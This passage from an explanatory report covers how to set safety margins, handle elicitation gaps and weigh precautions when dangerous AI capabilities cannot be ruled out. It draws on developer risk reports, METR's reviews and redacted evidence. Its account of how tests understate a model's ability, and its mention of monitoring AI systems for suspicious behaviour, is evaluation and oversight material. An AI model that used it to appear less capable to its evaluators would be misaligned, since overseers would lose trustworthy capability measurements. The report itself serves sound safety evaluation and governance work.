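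More often, the evaluator suspects a shortfall but doesn't know its size. The shortfall is very unlikely to be negative, because imperfect elicitation usually makes a model look worse. If the true score is between 1 and 1.5 times the measured score, a reasonable central value for the correction factor is about 1.22, the square root of 1.5, with an uncertainty of a factor of 1.22 in either direction. The evaluator multiplies the measured score by the full 1.22 and combines only the remaining uncertainty with the sampling error.

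| What the evaluator knows about elicitation | Upper estimate in three months |
|---|---|
| It could have raised or lowered the score by up to 1.5 times | 32 hours |
| It lowered the score by an unknown factor of up to 1.5 | 36 hours |
| It lowered the score by a factor of 1.5 | 43 hours |

The errors may also be related. For example, a small token budget can make a model fail the longest tasks, which lowers its score and leaves fewer useful results for estimating its horizon. If the two errors always rose and fell together, the logarithmic method would also give 43 hours. An evaluator who can't explain why the errors are independent should use a figure closer to 43 hours than to 32.

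The evaluator should also correct in full for known biases that overstate the score. If good evidence that the fitted curve overstates the horizon justifies a 30% reduction, like the one METR's shared-slope analysis produced for Opus 4.6, the starting point falls from 8 hours to 5.6. Multiplying all three factors then gives 30 hours. The evaluator should require equally good evidence for reductions and increases, especially when a reduction would bring the result below the threshold.

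The sampling factor of 2 is also optimistic for a test near its ceiling. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was about 5.5 times its estimate. With that factor, a measured horizon of 8 hours could mean a true horizon of 44 hours today, before any allowance for elicitation or growth. When the uncertainty is that large, a better set of long tasks would be more useful than a more careful calculation.

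#### What the growth factor covers

The factor of 1.78 is an estimate of the gain from both successor models and better tools around a model, so it applies in full to a forecast of the next models' ability. A model's weights don't change between tests unless someone trains it further, so an evaluator deciding whether to release a particular model shouldn't assume that its ability will double every 3.6 months.

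Without the growth factor, the upper estimate for the current model is 18 or 24 hours, depending on the method. Both figures are below the threshold, but people may find better ways to use the model. AISI found a sevenfold gain on hacking tasks with a larger token budget, and a similar gain would take an 8-hour model past 40 hours. The evaluator should estimate such gains separately and count them only once, either under elicitation or under growth.

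A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model when a new technique makes it more capable, so the safety margin must cover every improvement that others might make for as long as the model remains in use.

For successor models, the time between tests can matter more than the method of combining errors. If the developer tested every six months instead of every three, the upper estimates would be 57 and 76 hours, both well above the 40-hour threshold. The evaluator can also calculate how long the margin lasts. The upper estimate reaches 40 hours after about 4.2 months if the errors are independent and after about 2.7 months if there is a known shortfall, so a three-month interval is short enough only in the first case.

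The same calculation gives an early-warning threshold when 40 hours is divided by the total margin. The threshold is a measured horizon of about 10 hours with independent errors, or 7.5 hours with a known shortfall. The model's 8-hour result triggers the 7.5-hour threshold but not the 10-hour one. An evaluator who sets the threshold before the test must decide how to treat elicitation without knowing which answer will be more convenient.

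### The scale may not be even

All these calculations assume that a given factor represents about the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no existing measure of AI capability justifies that assumption. An extra ten points on a benchmark, or an extra hour of time horizon, may be a large improvement at one level and a small one at another, whereas an extra degree on a thermometer means the same amount of extra heat at 10 degrees as at 30.

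Lewis gives an example from METR's results, where the 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If every minute represented the same amount of ability, the update to Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

Safety margins that use factors avoid this absurdity because they treat each doubling as an equal step. Lewis suggests this might be roughly right because the time people need seems to rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so equal steps in ability could each multiply task length by the same factor. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points on the raw score, so the gap between 8 and 40 hours is about 14 points.

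However, the raw score depends on which tasks METR included. Its set combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and Lewis notes that progress appears to speed up at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. Some of the apparent acceleration might therefore come from the test. If so, a growth factor based on the doubling time would partly reflect the choice of tasks.

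Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, which is more direct evidence that a fixed factor can give different amounts of protection. A model with a 5-minute horizon would have been five times below a 25-minute threshold, but a very small improvement could have taken it across. The same factor offers more protection between 8 and 40 hours if difficulty keeps rising at that length. The older tasks can't fully show whether it does, because none is longer than 30 hours.

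A safety margin measured in computation has the same weakness, because a sixfold increase may bring a small gain at one level and a dangerous new ability at another. METR intended its 2024 protocol to provide an "evenly-spaced" measure that developers could use to describe their safety buffers, but acknowledged at the time that it hadn't shown that the score rose smoothly with computation.

The objection applies most strongly to using a factor measured on one part of the scale to adjust scores on another. If better prompts made a model's horizon 1.5 times as long on one-hour tasks, that is weak evidence of how much they would help on 40-hour tasks. The objection also applies to treating any fixed ratio, such as a score at one-fifth of the threshold, as safe for every capability.

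Uncertainty about scale matters much less for comparisons that depend only on order. If one model consistently does better than another on relevant tasks, it is probably more capable, whatever the size of the gap. Margins expressed as time are also less affected than margins expressed as factors. Suppose earlier models took five months to progress from first completing one kind of attack to first completing a harder one. That interval stays the same however anyone numbers the scale between them. It is a useful guide for a developer whose model has just completed the easier attack, if progress hasn't sped up since. If no model has completed the harder attack yet, the evaluator has to extrapolate and accept the uncertainty about scale.

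Evaluators can use past results to test a margin, just as they can to test a prediction. They apply the margin to the best model's score at several earlier test dates and check whether the models released before the next test stayed within it. If a fourfold margin would have failed in two of eight intervals, it is too small, regardless of what a fourfold difference in score means in practice. The check is most relevant when the past results come from the same kind of task and from levels close to the threshold.

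The early-warning threshold can be a task instead of a number. A developer worried about the 160-hour intrusion could decide to start work on a month-long simulation, and on the safeguards a more capable model might need, as soon as any model completes AISI's 20-hour simulated attack. The developer would need good reason to think that a model will manage the shorter attack well before the longer one, but wouldn't need to know how many times more capable models must become to manage the longer one.

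## Decide and report when danger cannot be ruled out

Suppose a developer is worried about a month-long intrusion, but its model has passed all the tests it has, which are two-hour tasks, and a longer simulation isn't ready. The developer can treat the model as above the capability threshold and apply the stronger precautions, or hold it back while testers prepare something harder. It can also accept the risk for reasons unrelated to the score, for example because only a few vetted partners will use the model. It would then need separate evidence that the partners are trustworthy and that nobody else can get access.

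A developer that carries on as before because nobody has proved the model dangerous is also accepting the risk, but without giving a reason.

### When precautions are worth their cost

Suppose the stronger precautions cost 1 unit, counting slower development and the inconvenience to legitimate users. Leaving a dangerous model unguarded costs 50 units on average, a figure that already allows for the chance that nobody misuses it. If the precautions prevent all of that harm, they pay when the probability p that the model has the capability satisfies

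50p > 1, or p > 2%

More generally, precautions that cost C and prevent a fraction e of a loss L are worth taking when the probability p is greater than C ÷ (e × L). If they prevented only 60% of the loss, the break-even probability would rise from 2% to 3.3%.

The table applies the rule to three results from the earlier Bayes calculation. Its last column shows how large the loss from an unguarded dangerous model must be to justify spending 1 unit on precautions.

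| Result | Chance that the model has the capability | Expected loss without precautions | Loss at which precautions start to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the easier proxy | 18% | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Fails the harder proxy | 6% | 3.2 | 16 |
| Fails the easier proxy | 0.4% | 0.2 | 226 |

With a loss of 50, the precautions are worth taking in the first two cases. In the second, the 6% probability is three times the break-even probability, which may surprise a developer who finds a failure reassuring.

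The last column is useful when people can't agree on the loss. After a pass on the easier proxy, anyone who thinks an unguarded dangerous model would cause more than about six times as much loss as the precautions should want the precautions. After a failure, the threshold is 226 times.

If more than about 9% of dangerous models failed the easier test, instead of the 2% in the example, a model that failed would have more than a 2% chance of being dangerous, and the precautions would then be worth taking.

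### Whether another test could change the decision

Before paying for a harder test, a developer can check whether any result would change its decision. Suppose a model has passed the easier proxy, so its chance of having the capability is 18%. The developer now runs the harder proxy, which 40% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones pass. Assume that the two tests make their errors independently. A pass raises the probability to 90%, and a failure lowers it to 12%. Both are far above 2%, so the developer should adopt the precautions either way and has no reason to wait for the result.

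A test can justify dropping the precautions only if dangerous models rarely fail it. Suppose 95% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would pass a realistic month-long simulation. If the model failed, the probability that it is dangerous would fall from 18% to 1.2%, below the break-even point.

About a quarter of the models that reached this stage would pass the simulation and need precautions, at an average cost of 0.25 units per model tested. The few dangerous models that failed the simulation would add an expected loss of 0.45 units per model tested. The total of 0.70 is less than the 1 unit per model it would cost to guard them all, so the simulation is worth up to 0.30 units per model, minus the cost of guarding the model during the test.

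Skipping that guard would add more expected loss than the test could save. Without precautions, the expected loss over the model's whole period of use is 8.9 units. If the simulation took a tenth of that period and the developer left the model unguarded during it, the expected loss would be about 0.9 units, three times what the test could save.

### Claude Opus 4 and the reports that came with it

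Anthropic faced this choice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It applied a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, without establishing that the model required them. The company had designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model but could not do so for Claude Opus 4, and that a firm conclusion would take more detailed study.

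The decision fits well with the rule of weighing a precaution's burden against the harm it could prevent. Anthropic kept the burden low by blocking only a narrow range of weapons-related requests, which most users would never make, and by making the model's weights harder to steal. When the burden is low and the potential loss is enormous, even a small probability of that loss justifies acting. The company could also have relaxed the safeguards later if better tests had ruled out the danger.

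Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time and decided that it didn't need the stricter safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the 2025 review of company reports discussed earlier, found that decision much harder to follow. Anthropic gave results from many biology tests and mentioned thresholds for them, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had determined its decision. It repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which is weak evidence because a model can be less capable than a possibly dangerous one and still be dangerous.

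Stein-Perlman made a similar complaint about Opus 4's cyber tests. Anthropic named two sets of network challenges as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. On the first, Opus 4 solved the one easy exercise and one of three medium ones, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had solved none of the four. On the second, which had three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did generally better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two. Anthropic still concluded that it had ruled out dangerous cyber ability.

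Two successes on four exercises are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. Those results alone couldn't have ruled out much, whatever score Anthropic would have considered dangerous. The company may have had other evidence, but readers needed to know what it was and how it outweighed the improvement over Sonnet 3.7.

Other companies had the same problem. OpenAI said its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking exercises, but its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. The company didn't say what score would have been sufficient. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests related to weapons without comparing them with human scores or saying what results would have changed its conclusion.

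Stein-Perlman recommends that companies publish their test results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their conclusions. This should take little effort. Stein-Perlman also doubts that the results influence companies' decisions much. If that is right, better explanations would help outsiders more than they would change those decisions.

### AI research at Anthropic in 2026

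In 2026, Anthropic had to judge how much its models were speeding up AI research, a capability that was harder to test. The company's threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of progress, which Zinner notes is not the same as a doubling of researchers' productivity. Its policy also requires that the trend be likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Anthropic's February risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR considered too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR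 based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

On 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, the company rated the risk from automated research as "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products. The company said this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

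METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

METR published its review of the August report on 5 November. It calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who sees "less than two" could easily imagine 1.3, so METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. The two organisations disagreed less about the threshold itself. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't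 crossed it by 15 July.

#### What METR could and couldn't publish

The same day, METR released a broader study of the company's progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. The team didn't try the unreleased models themselves.

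Their main public measurement combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. The interval does not include uncertainty about the method. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

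The measurements left several questions open, which METR and Anthropic answered using their own judgment.

| Question | What the data showed | What METR or Anthropic judged |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are the models improving? | Benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before | METR: about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising |
| Is AI responsible? | Training computation didn't grow faster | METR: AI probably accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration |
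| Had Anthropic met its threshold by July? | One private indicator implied 1.97 | Most of the relevant researchers: probably not, though METR found it plausible |
| Had it met the threshold by November? | The 9 November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't find that this model met it | Anthropic: yes, because of expected progress |

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this figure little weight. People can finish their own tasks sooner and still have to wait for a training run, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly the company's models improve.

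Readers couldn't check much of the reasoning behind the judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could describe some of what it had seen only in general terms, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so people might still have disagreed if all of it had been published.

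#### The announcement of 10 November

Anthropic's warnings to investors changed as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its filing of 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

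Relying on a forecast was reasonable. Benchmark trends show acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place, and METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. A developer that waited for a clear ratio above 2 could act too late. Precautions can be justified without one. At a 40% probability, they are justified if the loss they prevent is more than two and a half times the loss they impose.

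Meeting the threshold also commits Anthropic to only limited measures. Its plans include recording critical development activity, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and testing its models' alignment more systematically. The policy's more demanding measures are only recommendations for the industry. If the forecast turned out to be wrong, the company would have done some extra monitoring and security research, much of which would still be useful.

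### The cost of precaution on weak evidence

The cost rule makes precautions seem like a small burden because the example sets their cost at 1. Critics can fairly object that real precautions delay useful products and that, as models pass more of the easy tests, developers will rarely be able to rule out danger for a new model. In the worked example, 82% of the models that pass the easier proxy don't have the capability, so most of the precautions would be unnecessary.

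Precautions can be worthwhile even when most of them are unnecessary. If each unguarded dangerous model caused a loss of 50 units, guarding all 548 models that pass would cost 548 units and prevent an expected loss of 4,900. If each caused a loss of only 5 units, the same precautions would prevent an expected loss of 490, which is less than they cost. The objection therefore holds for expensive measures against modest harms, and a developer should have to defend its estimates of the cost and the harm.

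A developer can also choose precautions that match the strength of the evidence. Suppose a light measure, such as closer monitoring of users, costs 0.2 units and prevents 60% of the harm, while the full precautions cost 1 unit and prevent all of it.

| Chance that the model has the capability | No precautions | Light measure | Full precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | **0.2** | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 3% | 1.5 | **0.8** | 1.0 |
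| 6% | 3.0 | **1.4** | **1.0** |
| 18% | 9.0 | 3.8 | **1.0** |

Each figure is the cost of the measure plus the expected loss that remains. The light measure is cheapest between about 0.7% and 4%, and the full precautions are cheapest above that. At 3%, the full precautions still cost less than doing nothing, so a developer that considered only those two options would adopt them and miss the cheaper light measure.

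Governments can apply the same idea. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) offer 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* They call these "low-regret" because the measures should be worth adopting even if the feared acceleration is smaller or slower than expected.

Barnett and Thiergart go much further, proposing that regulators halt development when a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests, for example that the proxy tasks are valid and that testers got the model's best performance. They also think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well, so their rule could stop a lot of work. If the loss from a halt were 20 units instead of 1, the break-even probability would be 40%, and an 18% chance of danger wouldn't justify halting. Someone who fears a permanent catastrophe would put the loss from a dangerous model far above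 50 units, which might justify a halt at a much lower probability. The dispute is mostly about the size of that second loss, which no capability test can measure.

### Judgment that outsiders cannot check

Another weakness of precaution based on judgment is that outsiders can't tell whether the judgment is good. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views.

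Cotra expects three benefits from this. Competing companies could learn which safety methods work and copy them, since they rarely share such details in private. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. Everyone could also judge the evaluators themselves, which would make it harder for a company to hire friendly ones.

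Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is somewhat persuasive, because publishing a way to accelerate AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. It is a weaker reason to withhold the size and timing of the expected acceleration, because competitors would learn much less from these about how to achieve it. A developer could publish a forecast and say what result would prove it wrong, while keeping its methods secret.

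Giving an independent evaluator private access is a partial answer. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where redactions mattered. But readers have to trust METR, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR admitted criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

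Bodies with more power could see the rest of the report. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, though The Next Web wrote in August that the trust hadn't done so.

Demands for openness can also discourage companies from volunteering bad news. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was initially sceptical of the periodic reports but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it could have withheld. If critics punish every admission, other companies may decide to publish less. Legal requirements on all companies would reduce the incentive to do so.

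Even a detailed report can obscure a decision if the developer changes the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" would-be builders. By August it covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give would-be builders significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but readers can judge that only if the developer reports the result under both versions and explains the change.

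### Writing a results statement

Barnett and Thiergart recommend that developers publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, and have outside experts review both. They argue that without such reasons, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond the specific tests. Developers can put this into practice with a short results statement that lists the measurements, the assumptions and the decision separately.

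The report should include enough detail about the method for readers to interpret the numbers. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. On part of another such test, RE-Bench, a version of Claude scored 0.51 when METR tested it and later 0.21 when Anthropic did. Anthropic cautioned that the scores weren't directly comparable, but a reader who saw only the lower one could badly misjudge the model.

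Suppose a developer publishes this conclusion: "Our model does not pose a serious cyber risk. It did no better than its predecessor on our hacking tasks, and nothing suggests that it could carry out a major attack." Both models had passed all 50 of those tasks, which were two hours long. The developer had also tried the new model on a 20-hour simulated attack but left out the result. An honest version follows.

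| Part | Rewritten statement |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The model passed all 50 two-hour hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. It completed a 20-hour simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. |
| Differences from the harm | The feared intrusion would take a skilled attacker 160 hours. The tests are shorter and have no active defenders, which makes them easier. They also block internet access, which makes them harder. |
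| Ceiling | The two-hour tasks can't show whether the model is stronger than its predecessor, which also passed them all. The 20-hour attack still has room for improvement, but ten attempts are consistent with a success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. |
| Elicitation | Testers used a version that doesn't refuse and allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Five of the eight failures on the 20-hour attack ran out of tokens, so a larger budget would probably raise the success rate. |
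| Safety margin | The capability threshold is success in 10% of attempts at the 160-hour intrusion. The developer can't calculate a margin, because the tests give no upper limit on the model's ability at that length. |
| Conclusion | The tests don't rule out the capability. The developer's security staff judge that there is a 10% to 30% chance that the model has it. The developer's precautions pay above 2%, so it will treat the model as above the threshold and give access only to vetted partners. |
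| What would change it | The developer will review the restriction if the model fails 29 attempts in a row at a realistic 160-hour simulation, with 240 million tokens per attempt. That would show with 95% confidence that its success rate there is below 10%. |

A reader can now reject the staff's estimate as too high and still use the rest of the statement. The developer's own figures wouldn't justify the restriction if the model had only a 1% chance of completing the longer attack, but a critic who argues for that estimate would have to explain why the chance is so low when the model sometimes completes a 20-hour attack.

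If the decision depends on a forecast, the last row should also give a date and the measurement expected by then. Some details, such as the software flaws used in the tasks, could help attackers. The developer can show these details to outside reviewers and state publicly what it has withheld.
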